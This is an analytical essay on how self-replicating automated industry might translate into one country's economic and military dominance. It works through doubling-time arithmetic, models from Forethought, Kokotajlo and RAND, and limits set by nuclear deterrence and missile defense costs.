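Steady automation could also produce very uneven growth. Suppose every product needs 100 tasks, machines take over one a year, and displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks. If machine capacity keeps up, output first doubles after 50 years, when 50 human tasks remain. The next doubling takes 25 years. Going from two human tasks to one doubles output in a single year.

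Erdil and Besiroglu use this effect to argue that gradual automation could still end in explosive growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues also allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Slow growth during most of the transition is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay slow.

### Permits and bans

A two-year wait for a permit slows growth less than two years of construction, because the wait ties up hardly any steel or machinery and an owner who expects to expand can apply early. But if the permit office can approve only 100 plants a year, growth becomes linear once it reaches that limit. Binder's fastest build times exclude permit delays.

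Local opposition can keep a plant out of one town, but the builder can often find another. Binder argues that the same is true of states and countries. If one American state bans the robots, the builders move to a neighboring state. If the United States gives up the technology and China doesn't, China gains a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting, and Binder expects that at least one would agree to host the robots.

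This assumes that an automated economy could start almost anywhere. If the smallest workable seed is close to a whole industrial economy, few countries could defy a ban. If it also needs advanced chips, governments could enforce the ban through the few suppliers, and a tighter chip supply could make regulation more effective.

Erdil and Besiroglu compare restrictions on AI to nuclear arms control, which hasn't stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. They put the chance that regulation would prevent explosive growth at 10 to 33 percent. They think enforcement would get harder over time, because better software and cheaper hardware reduce the cost of training a capable AI system.

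Their historical example is Britain's attempt to keep skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually gave up. This is good evidence that valuable technology is hard to contain, but weaker evidence about a ban that all the major powers wanted to keep, because Britain was using the machines itself.

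Slow adoption might only postpone growth. Binder calls a delay of a few years a "rounding error" because nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting whether rapid growth will happen at all. But a delay matters much more in a race, where a rival that adopts the technology two years sooner could get two doublings ahead.

### Who would want the output

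Households can use only so many cars, so demand might not keep up with an economy that doubled every year. At first there would be plenty of unmet demand. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. But people would need money to buy these goods, and automation could take away their wages. The recent slowdown in solar power, which left factories idle and caused large losses, is evidence that weak sales can hold production well below capacity.

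A fast-growing machine economy depends less on consumers because most of its output goes to other factories. Steel mills supply the makers of excavators, which dig ore for more steel mills. Private investors would still hesitate to build a factory if they expected no eventual demand for its products.

A government that wants weapons doesn't need customers. How many it wants depends on what its rivals have, and an arms race has no natural point at which both sides have enough. An owner who wants a larger industrial empire, on Earth or in space, has no natural stopping point either. The government would still have to divert steel, power and machines from other uses, and its citizens might resist.

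## How a head start turns into a share of world production

If a government has the machines, the permits and the will to keep its factories replicating, its share of world production depends on how early it starts, how much industry it already controls and how soon others obtain the same machines.

### Two countries on the same path

Imagine two countries with equally large industries that automate in exactly the same way, except that one starts L years later. Once both are growing, the follower always produces what the leader produced L years earlier. The leader has grown by a factor of e^(rL) since then, so for a doubling time of T years,

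leader's output / follower's output = e^(rL) = 2^(L/T).

If the doubling time T is one year, a two-year head start means four times the production, the figure Binder gives. If T is five years, the same head start means only 1.3 times the production.

| Doubling time | 1-year head start | 2-year head start | 5-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
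| 1.2 years | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 18 times |
| 5 years | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |

The leader needs a head start of 3.3 doubling times to produce ten times as much as the follower. That is four years if the doubling time is 1.2 years, and almost 17 years if it is five.

A head start is worth less in the first few years, when growth is still slow. Binder expects electricity generation to double after four years and again two years later. On that schedule, a country two years ahead would have quadrupled its generation by its sixth year, while the follower, then in its fourth year, would have doubled its own. The leader would be generating twice as much electricity as the follower, not three or four times as much.

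### One fast economy among slow ones

Rivals may also fail to follow at all, at least for a while. Suppose the leader starts with a share s of world output and grows at rate r, while everyone else grows at rate g. The leader matches the rest of the world combined when

s × e^(rt) = (1 − s) × e^(gt),

which happens after

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / (r − g) years.

The table assumes the rest of the world grows at 3 percent a year. The middle column uses the doubling time Binder calculated for emergency operating hours, with delays included.

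| Starting share of world output | T = 1 month | T = 1.2 years | T = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (about that of the United States) | 1.6 months | 2 years | 10 years |
| 5% | 4 months | 5 years | 27 years |
| 1% | 7 months | 8 years | 42 years |
| 0.1% | 10 months | 13 years | 64 years |

A small country could still gain a large share of world production if its rivals don't adopt the new machines. With a doubling time of 1.2 years, a country that starts at a tenth of the size of a larger one needs roughly four more years to reach the same share. With a doubling time of five years, it needs more than two decades longer, and the rest of the world seems unlikely to ignore the machines for that long.

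These times are too short for an economy that first has to rebuild its industries. In Binder's transition model, a country that starts with a quarter of world output would take roughly six to eight years, rather than two, to match the rest of the world in energy output.

Growth under full automation could also be much slower than Binder calculates. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker where he works, published a model of poor countries' growth that uses a rate of about 18 percent a year, a figure from economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. At that rate, an economy doubles in 4.2 years, and one with a quarter of world output needs eight years to match the rest of the world's output, even without a slow start.

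### Starting from a single seed

A lone self-replicating factory has much more growing to do. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, estimate that all the solid objects people have made and still use weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes. A 100-tonne seed factory would have to grow by a factor of 11 billion to reach that mass, or about 33 doublings. This takes 33 years if the factory doubles every year, and a little over three years if it doubles every five weeks.

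Human-made mass has doubled about every 20 years, and this growth would add about two years to the time the slower factory needs to catch up. But total mass overstates what the factory must match, because most of it is concrete and gravel in roads and buildings. If matching the relevant industry took only 1 percent of that mass, the seed would still need 27 doublings.

The five-week figure is also doubtful for a lone seed. It is Carl Feynman's estimate for the Autofac, which depends on ordinary industry for steel and electronics. Autofacs would need more of both than that industry could supply long before they outweighed it. A factory that makes its own metal, chips and power would probably be closer to the one-year case.

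A slow replicator needs control of existing industry to matter soon, because each tenfold increase in the size of the seed saves 3.3 doublings. At a one-year doubling time, an owner who started with 100 million tonnes of suitable equipment instead of 100 tonnes would save 20 years. No plausible improvement in the seed's design would save as much unless it cut the doubling time to a few months.

A wealthy company would start with more capital than a lone seed but less than a country. Forethought considers an AI company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company would need nearly nine doublings to overtake everyone else, which would take almost nine months if its capital doubled monthly and almost nine years if it doubled annually. During that time, it would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI and prevent its own government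 from intervening.

Forethought at first thought monthly doubling was unlikely soon after AI could replace human workers. It later called such growth more plausible if AI had already improved its own software very rapidly. A company with ordinary machines, though, would have to keep both a monopoly and a government's permission for nine years, which is a long time.

### When rivals copy the machines

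A country that steals the plans for an automated steel mill saves the years of engineering but still has to build the mill. The head start in the formula is therefore the time between when the two countries start multiplying their factories, not between when they finish their designs.

If factories double in size every year and a rival working alone starts building two years after the leader, the leader ends up four times as large. If the rival steals the finished design and starts after only six months, the leader ends up 1.4 times as large. But if the rival gets the same plans after five years, the leader is already 32 times as large. Copying the design stops the ratio from rising but doesn't remove the existing lead.

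A rival with more industry can remove it. If the leader starts with capacity A and the follower with capacity B, their eventual ratio is

(A/B) × 2^(L/T).

A follower that starts with twice the leader's capacity cancels one doubling time of the leader's head start. If every other country joins a coalition against a leader with 25 percent of world output, the coalition starts three times as large as the leader. The leader then needs a head start of 1.6 doubling times to match the coalition, and 2.6 to reach twice its size. If capacity doubles every 1.2 years, these head starts are 1.9 and 3.1 years. If it doubles every five years, they are about 8 and 13 years.

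Forethought expects a lot of copying unless a government works hard to prevent it. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology already developed elsewhere. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training methods. A government could hardly stop foreigners from obtaining a single robot and taking it apart.

Companies would also spread the machines for profit. In Forethought's example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to build robots with the factories and tools already there. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so most of the first self-replicating robots might be too. Each generation would build the next in the same places. The American government could forbid its companies to sell this help abroad, but they would lose a lot of revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese competitors.

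For the same reason, the country with the best AI may not gain the most from automated industry. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), rapid AI progress that depended only on better software would concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also depended on robots building more chip plants, power would spread across the industrial base, and China and the Gulf states would have a better chance because of their strong industry and permissive regulation.

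However, automation could make it harder for poorer countries to catch up. Many of them attracted factories with cheap labor, which matters much less when machines do the work. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that labor-saving technology could reverse the gains these countries have made from joining the world economy. Low wages also delay automation, since in the Coefficient Giving model it pays to use a machine only once it does a task more cheaply than a person. A government afraid of falling behind could still buy robots before they are profitable.

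### Whether a lead in time can last

Many people expect competition to keep the major powers roughly level. They think AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many countries and companies sharing in growth through trade, imitation and theft. They also think that no single project is likely to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and that the weaker powers can form a coalition against the strongest.

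Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued against this view while accepting its comparison with the Industrial Revolution. He thought a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the past 300 years. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

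In Kokotajlo's model, the leader uses everything that others publish and its own secret discoveries, so it doesn't have to out-innovate the rest of the world. He also doubted that spying would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union, for instance, had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb.

A few months later, he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate up a ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of their acceleration instead comes from a strong wind blowing on both, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind stands for public discoveries, which speed up the leader and its rivals alike.

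Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout accelerating progress would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in the past. He also quoted Paul Christiano, whom others often cite for the opposing view, as agreeing that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead".

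The correction for shared progress matters less for factories than for ideas. A published discovery helps everyone at once, whereas a steel mill adds only to the capacity of whoever controls it. If two countries each build their own mills without sharing progress, the formula 2^(L/T) describes the gap between them. But if both buy their chips and machine tools from the same suppliers, those suppliers' progress helps both, and the follower can reduce its lag.

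Even if the leader keeps its lead, slow doubling limits its advantage. With a doubling time of 1.2 years, Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years for the lead makes the leader 1.2 to 5.7 times as large as an otherwise equal country. With a doubling time of five years, a three-year lead makes it only 1.5 times as large. Kokotajlo's range therefore includes both a narrow margin and a very large one, and the outcome depends on the kind of delay that espionage or slow permitting could cause.

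### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's main argument that one country might outgrow everyone else relies on growth that keeps getting faster. More robots produce more output, which pays for more robots and better technology, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Its illustration uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k sets the pace. Suppose two economies start at 2 and 1, and k is 0.05 per year. After five years they have reached 4 and 1.33, a ratio of three. After nine years they have reached 20 and 1.8, a ratio of 11. The larger economy keeps pulling away although both follow the same rule. (The formula soon gives infinite output, so it can only describe growth for a limited time.)

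With fixed methods, both economies would have the same von Neumann growth rate, so neither would outgrow the other. Forethought's argument therefore depends on technology improving as industry grows, which a conservative case leaves out. The argument may still be right, and Binder himself expects AI to transform production methods within a few doublings, but the speed of that change is much harder to estimate than how fast known machines could multiply.

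Trade adds another condition, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. A United States with 25 percent of world output would fall behind if the other 75 percent formed a single bloc. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest in this way. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose as much, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States alone would have about 73 percent.

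A leader that stopped trading would lose access to parts it can't make. Forethought imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. It argues that the leader might accept this, since dominance would be worth a few weeks of slower growth. But recovering from such a loss takes 1.6 doublings, which is 11 days for an economy that doubles every week, two years for one that doubles every 1.2 years, and eight years for one that doubles every five.

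The loss might also be unequal, since the other countries could lose much less than the leader if they kept trading with one another. If a leader with 60 percent of world output shrank to a third of its size while the rest lost nothing, it would end up half as large as the rest combined. Forethought considers a gradual separation more plausible, with the leader replacing foreign suppliers as it grows. The leader could also threaten a break to get a trade deal that preserves its advantage.

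Export controls would have to last much longer for slow factories than for fast ones to secure the same lead. Suppose a bloc with half of world output keeps self-replicating factories from everyone else, whose output keeps growing at 3 percent a year. If the bloc's output doubled every 1.2 years, it would reach ten times the rest of the world's in about four years. If it doubled every five years, that would take about 21 years, and a smuggled robot or defecting engineer could end the monopoly before then.

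Members of such a bloc might also fear each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the remaining 51 could later exclude the other 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might overcome this fear. The problem is smaller for a single country, because its government can stop one part of the economy from breaking away.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips against authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power could also make such an effort. Forethought is unsure whether anyone could block the spread of technology well enough.

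### A simulation of catching up

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, simulates a contest between a leading and a following bloc. The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead in AI quality, AI adoption and computing hardware. After that, imitation narrows the gaps, while experience and investment widen them. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions.

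The follower's position was on course to recover in about 20 percent of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. A longer head start made this outcome more common but hardly changed how often the follower recovered.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't forecasts. One number in the model determines whether a lead in AI quality shrinks or grows on its own, and he drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. It was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, which meant that better AI automatically widened the lead. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs reached a hundredfold gap, nearly all because the leader invested its extra income in more hardware.

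Those 82 runs most closely resemble a contest between slow factories, and they suggest that imitation usually prevents extreme dominance when AI doesn't rapidly improve itself. But the model isn't a good test of self-replicating industry. Even its highest setting for hardware investment corresponds to about 10 percent of output, whereas an automated economy could reinvest most of what it makes. The model also leaves out trade in goods and the formation of alliances.

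Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. A package that restricted the leader's chips and slowed its hardware expansion succeeded in 68 percent of cases without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 6 percent with it. Keeping the leader's AI out of other markets succeeded in 15 percent of cases without self-reinforcing AI and in less than 1 percent with it. These results support acting against the leader's suppliers while the leader still depends on them.

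### Saving more than the leader

A follower can also catch up by consuming less. Suppose the leader reinvests half of the output it could use for growth, and the follower starts L years later but reinvests all of it. The leader then grows at half the follower's rate, so the follower catches up L years after it starts, whatever the doubling time.

The same arithmetic could give a country that saves more than others a growing share of the world's capital. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality keeps rising because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks Piketty was probably wrong about the past, when additional machines became less valuable without workers to use them. Full automation would remove that limit. In an interview with Forethought, Trammell discusses whether autocracies could outgrow democracies.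 An autocracy could more easily hold down consumption, though it would still have to invest the savings well.

### What happens when the leader runs out of room

If each country has its own ceiling, the follower eventually catches up. Suppose two equal countries each have room for six doublings and a doubling time of 1.2 years, and one has a two-year head start. The leader stops growing after about seven years, when it is 3.2 times as large as the follower, and the follower reaches the same size two years later. The leader has a large advantage for only about five years after the follower starts, and less if growth begins slowly.

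A shared limit on industrial growth favors the leader. Both countries draw on the same oil market and seabed minerals, and both add carbon dioxide to the same atmosphere. If total industrial output had to stop growing while the leader was 3.2 times as large as the follower, the leader would have 76 percent of their combined output, and the follower could expand only if the leader shrank. The leader would therefore gain from a worldwide limit on industry that froze each country at its current size.

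Forethought similarly argues that a leader that ran out of room on Earth would eventually lose its advantage as others caught up, but could make it permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy and materials first. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources. Other countries might foresee that the claim would leave them powerless, and they could use their 40 percent of world output to resist.

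## Whether greater production defeats rivals

Binder argues that a country with most of the world's industry could turn its steel, machines and electricity into power over its rivals. The argument holds only if factories can switch to making weapons, automated forces need few soldiers or workers, and a large enough surplus of weapons can overwhelm any defense.

### Turning machines into weapons

The Second World War is good evidence that factories can switch to making weapons. In May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 aircraft. Ilzetzki (2023) reports in *Learning by Necessity* that two economists estimated the United States lacked the capacity to make them, but American factories made nearly twice that number in 1944 alone. By the historian Richard Overy's count, aircraft output rose from about 13,000 in 1940 to 26,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942 and 86,000 in 1943. Output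 therefore doubled about every 1.1 years, close to the doubling time Binder calculates for an entire automated economy.

Aircraft production could grow that fast because the rest of the economy supplied it. Government purchases rose from 9 to 44 percent of GDP. Plants that had built aircraft almost by hand also changed to production lines. Ilzetzki estimates that each 1 percent increase in demand raised the average plant's productivity by a third of a percent.

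An automated economy should be easier to switch to military production, because at its fastest growth about 60 percent of its output would be construction, machinery, metals, electronics and vehicles. War on the Rocks reports that Chinese phone and battery makers have easily moved into making cars, drones and robots because these products share the same batteries, motors and electronics. Submarines and nuclear warheads would take longer, since they need specialized plants and years of testing.

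A large economy doesn't automatically have a large military, as the political scientist Joseph Nye points out in Project Syndicate's *Has Economic Power Replaced Military Might?*. The United States had the world's largest economy for decades before it became the leading military power. Armed forces can also be slow to use new technology. *Engines of Power*, a study of military electrification, found that electricity raised the capacity to produce weapons but took many decades to spread through the armed forces.

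Binder also argues that an automated state would need no defense workers and ever fewer soldiers, so a small country could field more firepower than a much more populous one. This mostly follows from his assumption that machines can do every job. Armies are still far from automating every job. In an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, the defense analyst Paul Scharre said people still controlled most drones remotely. He expects war to become too fast for human decisions, but not for decades.

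The weaker side could use the same machines. Hammes, in *Technological Change and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, expects new manufacturing technology to spread military power to smaller groups and states. A country with a tenth of its rival's production might still be able to make more drones than any army has today.

### How much a surplus counts in battle

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out in 1916 how an advantage in numbers could affect a battle. Suppose two forces have A and B units, and each unit destroys enemy units at a constant rate, a for the first force and b for the second. Losses then follow

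dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA,

which means that

aA² − bB²

stays constant throughout the battle. This is Lanchester's square law. A force's strength is proportional to the quality of its units but to the square of their number.

If 1,000 drones fight 500 equally good ones until one side has none left, the larger force ends with

√(1,000² − 500²) = 866 drones.

Under Lanchester's square law, a force of 1,000 drones that fights 500 equally effective drones destroys all 500 and loses 134. Against 100 drones, it would lose only five. To fight the larger force to a draw, 500 drones would each have to be four times as effective, and 100 drones would each have to be 100 times as effective.

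The law assumes that every unit can find and hit any enemy unit, switches to another target immediately after destroying one, and that both sides commit all their units at once. If the two forces can only meet a few at a time in a narrow pass, equally good drones destroy each other one for one, and the larger force ends with 500 instead of 866. The same is true if both sides fire blindly into the area where the other is hiding, because a larger force then also gives the enemy more to hit.

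Real battles give the square law mixed support. It fits American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945 well, but later analyses of the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes found no clear fit. It also leaves out retreat, supply and reinforcements. Reinforcements would help the larger producer, which could lose repeated evenly matched battles and still have drones left when its rival ran out.

### What past wars suggest

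Greater production helped the Allies win the Second World War. By Overy's count, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made about 163,000 aircraft in 1944, while Germany and Japan made 68,000. But in 1940 Germany had conquered France with fewer tanks than France and Britain had, in a six-week campaign that left production little time to matter.

The size of an economy doesn't determine how many weapons it makes. In 1942, the Soviet Union made more than twice as many tanks as Germany with less than a third as much steel.

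The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their forces matters more than how many they have. Since the First World War, armies have had the firepower to destroy almost anything they can see. Troops survive by spreading out, using cover, moving in small units while others fire on the enemy to cover them, and holding reserves behind deep defenses. An army that does this badly can lose to a much smaller one. Biddle found that economic size, population and troop numbers each predicted the winners of wars since 1900 little better than chance.

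Other studies find a larger role for wealth. The political scientist Michael Beckley found that multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per person predicts winners better than GDP alone, because a populous but poor country needs much of its output to feed and govern its people. An automated economy would have less of this burden, so the same output should make it more powerful.

Very unequal wars are the closest comparison for a leader far ahead of everyone else. Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong, by a measure that combined population and armed forces. The stronger side won about 70 percent of them, but no more than half of those that began after 1950. Sam Winter-Levy, a national security researcher, noted on the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States lost in Vietnam and to the Taliban in Afghanistan despite clear technological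 dominance in both wars.

It is hard to know how far these defeats apply to robot armies. American casualties helped turn voters against the war in Vietnam, and a government that risked only machines might have fought on. If AI systems commanded both sides well, the differences in skill that Biddle emphasizes might shrink, and numbers would matter more. But machines don't make a population willing to accept foreign rule. A leader that wanted to dominate the world would have to destroy other countries' armies and also govern those countries, or at least make their governments obey.

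### Why nuclear weapons limit a conventional lead

A country that loses every conventional battle can still destroy its enemy's cities if its nuclear weapons survive. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. It depends on how many weapons survive and reach their targets, so the enemy's lead in tanks or drones doesn't reduce it.

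If a rival has 300 nuclear warheads and the leader destroys 90 percent of them in a surprise attack, 30 remain. A single warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Having ten times as many factories would not protect the leader from the remaining warheads unless those factories had made something that could find or stop them.

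Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but have had little success in forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes. If two countries started with equal output, one would have to double its output ten times while the other's stayed the same to reach that ratio. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States still has to avoid threatening anything that Russia's leaders might use nuclear weapons to protect.

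But deterrence still leaves a dominant producer a lot of freedom. Threats of nuclear war are most believable when a government's survival or territory is at stake, and much less so in disputes over export markets, unclaimed minerals or land in space. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a dominant producer could conquer or intimidate most others unless a nuclear power was willing to fight for them.

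Strategists also disagree about whether the leading country needs to destroy every enemy warhead. Many academics think it does, because even a few surviving warheads would cause unacceptable damage. American policy has long included "damage limitation", the aim of destroying as many enemy weapons as possible even if some survive. Supporters say losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and an enemy who knows this may back down. If they are right, a large industrial lead could bring bargaining power well before it made retaliation impossible.

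### Finding the submarines and launchers

Mass-produced machines could threaten a rival's second strike by finding its weapons, cutting them off from their commanders, or shooting them down after launch. Submarines are the hardest to find because seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided with each other underwater.

A very large industry could try to fill the oceans with listening devices. If one device could hear a submarine 5 kilometers away, it would cover about 80 square kilometers, and covering all the oceans would take about 4.6 million devices. A large car manufacturer makes more cars than that in a year. But if the rival made its submarines quiet enough to cut the range to 1 kilometer, covering the oceans would take 25 times as many devices. An industry that doubled every 1.2 years would need more than five years to grow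 that much.

The devices would also need power and a way to report what they heard, and some would have to sit in waters the rival controls. The rival could jam them, destroy them or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could mean losing dozens of cities.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. Swarms of cheap drones could watch far more roads than today's satellites can, but they would have to fly over the rival's territory, and the rival might treat that as the start of an attack. Satellites avoid that problem, but Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe how a country could counter them without advanced AI, for example by hanging nets over roads, building decoy trucks or driving the real ones faster.

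Attacking a rival's nuclear command system might delay retaliation but probably couldn't prevent it. Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground and might survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead. AI-assisted hacking is harder to assess because nobody can safely test it on a rival's nuclear network.

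### Shooting down the missiles

At any given moment, most missile interceptors in orbit are too far away to stop a launch. A solid-fuel missile burns for only about three minutes, and the defense needs about 45 seconds to detect it and plot its course, so only interceptors already nearby can reach it before it releases its warhead. The American Physical Society calculated how many interceptors are needed to have at least one within reach of each North Korean missile.

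| Missiles launched together | Interceptors, if firing is automatic | Interceptors, with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures assume that every interceptor works and that the missiles carry no countermeasures. The larger systems would be extremely expensive to build with ordinary industry. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a national missile defense with 7,800 orbiting interceptors would cost $1.191 trillion over 20 years, and that those interceptors could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*.

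A self-replicating industry could afford far more interceptors. China's Hami missile field has 110 silos. At 3,600 interceptors per missile, stopping a simultaneous launch from all of them would take almost 400,000 interceptors. These would cost about $500 billion, excluding launch costs, at $1.3 million each, the lowest cost considered in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026). An economy ten times the size of today's American one could pay for them with less than 1 percent of a year's output. It could probably afford them even at ten times the cost.

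The difficulty is that the rival can add missiles much more cheaply. The American Physical Society estimates that the defense would have to spend about 1,000 times as much as the offense to match each additional missile. The share of output the leader has to spend is then

rival's share × (cost ratio / output ratio).

If the rival spends 1 percent of its output on more missiles, a leader with ten times the rival's output would have to spend all of its own output to keep up (1% × 1,000/10). Cheaper satellites and launches might reduce the cost ratio from 1,000 to 100, and the leader would then have to spend 10 percent. These figures leave out the cost of the rival's warheads and assume that the rival launches all its missiles from one area within a few minutes.

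The rival could also make its missiles burn their fuel faster. Stein and colleagues consider a missile that burns for only 100 seconds, which would leave interceptors less than a minute to reach it if the defense took 45 seconds to fire. Or the rival could shoot down the interceptors. A 1990 study by a US nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that small ground-launched rockets would cost a fortieth as much as the undefended interceptors they destroyed, although today's anti-satellite weapons are probably much more expensive. About a fifth of the interceptors would also need replacing every year, though this would be a minor burden for an industry that doubled annually.

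Attacking the warheads later, as they coast through space, would give interceptors perhaps 15 minutes instead of less than three. But Defense One (2026) notes that defenses still can't distinguish warheads from decoys. Better AI might help, and an owner with enough interceptors could try to shoot at everything. But decoys are generally cheaper than interceptors, so the attacker would have the advantage in numbers here too. A rival could also avoid missile defenses by smuggling in a bomb or sending one to a port in an underwater drone.

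A leader would therefore need large advances in detection as well as production. Without them, its best hope is probably to limit the damage from a small arsenal. Ordinary factories seem unlikely to make nuclear war safe for the leader if its rival has a large arsenal and time to expand it.

### What slow growth costs

An industry that takes a year to double gives its rivals time to respond. Satellites can detect new mines, steel mills and power lines, and nobody could hide factories that used more electricity than a large country. Winter-Levy writes that rivals might not notice a sudden improvement in AI analysis of intelligence, but would notice an industrial expansion that covered the ocean in sensors. The American Physical Society expects a system of orbiting interceptors to take at least a decade to design and build. Automated factories might shorten that, but a rival's engineers could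 start developing faster missiles as soon as they saw the first launches.

Factories also stay in one place, so rivals know where to attack them. Suppose attackers destroy a constant share of an industry's capacity each month. The industry stops growing if they destroy capacity as fast as it adds it. The table compares slow factories with the Autofac and with hypothetical assemblers that double every week.

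| Doubling time | Monthly destruction that stops growth | Time to recover from losing 90% | Growth during six months of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 95% | 3 weeks | 67 million times |
| 5 weeks | 45% | 4 months | 37 times |
| 1.2 years | 5% | 4 years | 1.3 times |
| 5 years | 1% | 17 years | 1.1 times |

The first row assumes unlimited materials and energy, so its growth figure is only a rough guide to how little a late response would achieve. At that speed, rivals who waited six months would have lost their chance to catch up. With a doubling time of 1.2 years, the leader would be only a third larger after the same delay.

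Destroying even 5 percent of a large country's industry every month would still be difficult. German aircraft production rose from about 15,000 in 1942 to 40,000 in 1944 despite heavy Allied bombing. The bombers did much more damage when they attacked a bottleneck. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, German plants that made aviation fuel from coal produced 175,000 tons in April 1944 and only 5,000 in September, after repeated raids.

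An automated economy would have bottlenecks, such as chip plants, large transformers and the data centers that control its robots. Attackers might be able to stop much of its industry by sabotaging or hacking only these. If it still imported chips or parts it couldn't make itself, a blockade could do the same without damaging any factories. To protect itself, the owner could build spare plants, keep stockpiles or put critical equipment underground, but this would use some output that could have gone into growth.

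Assemblers could avoid many of these problems by starting from a tiny seed. If they doubled every day, one gram of them would become a million tonnes in 40 days, provided they had enough material and energy. A 100-tonne factory that doubled every year would take over 13 years to reach the same mass. The assemblers could stay inside an ordinary building for most of the 40 days and might produce sensors or weapons before anyone had designed a countermeasure. They are therefore much more alarming, though nobody knows how to build them.

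### Whether rivals would strike early

A country that expects to weaken relative to a rival has a reason to fight early. In July 1940, the US Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 percent, and Japanese naval planners expected the balance to worsen after 1941. Their fear of American production contributed to the decision to attack Pearl Harbor. The attack left American factories untouched and started a long war of production that Japan couldn't win.

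Governments have also held back when they had the advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't attack the Soviet Union to prevent it from getting the bomb. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program and decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

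A fast-growing industrial power would probably have nuclear weapons, which would protect its factories just as a rival's weapons would protect the rival. The rival would also be unsure how long the growth would last, and might depend on that power for trade. Copying the machines would usually be safer than bombing them. If the rival trusted its own nuclear weapons, it could accept a smaller share of world production without fearing conquest.

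An attack becomes more likely if the leader starts building something that could take away the rival's ability to retaliate. Putting hundreds of thousands of interceptors in place would take years, and the rival would see them being deployed and know that its weapons might soon be useless. The steps needed to turn an industrial lead into domination are therefore the ones most likely to provoke an attack, so a leader might not take them even if it had the industrial capacity.

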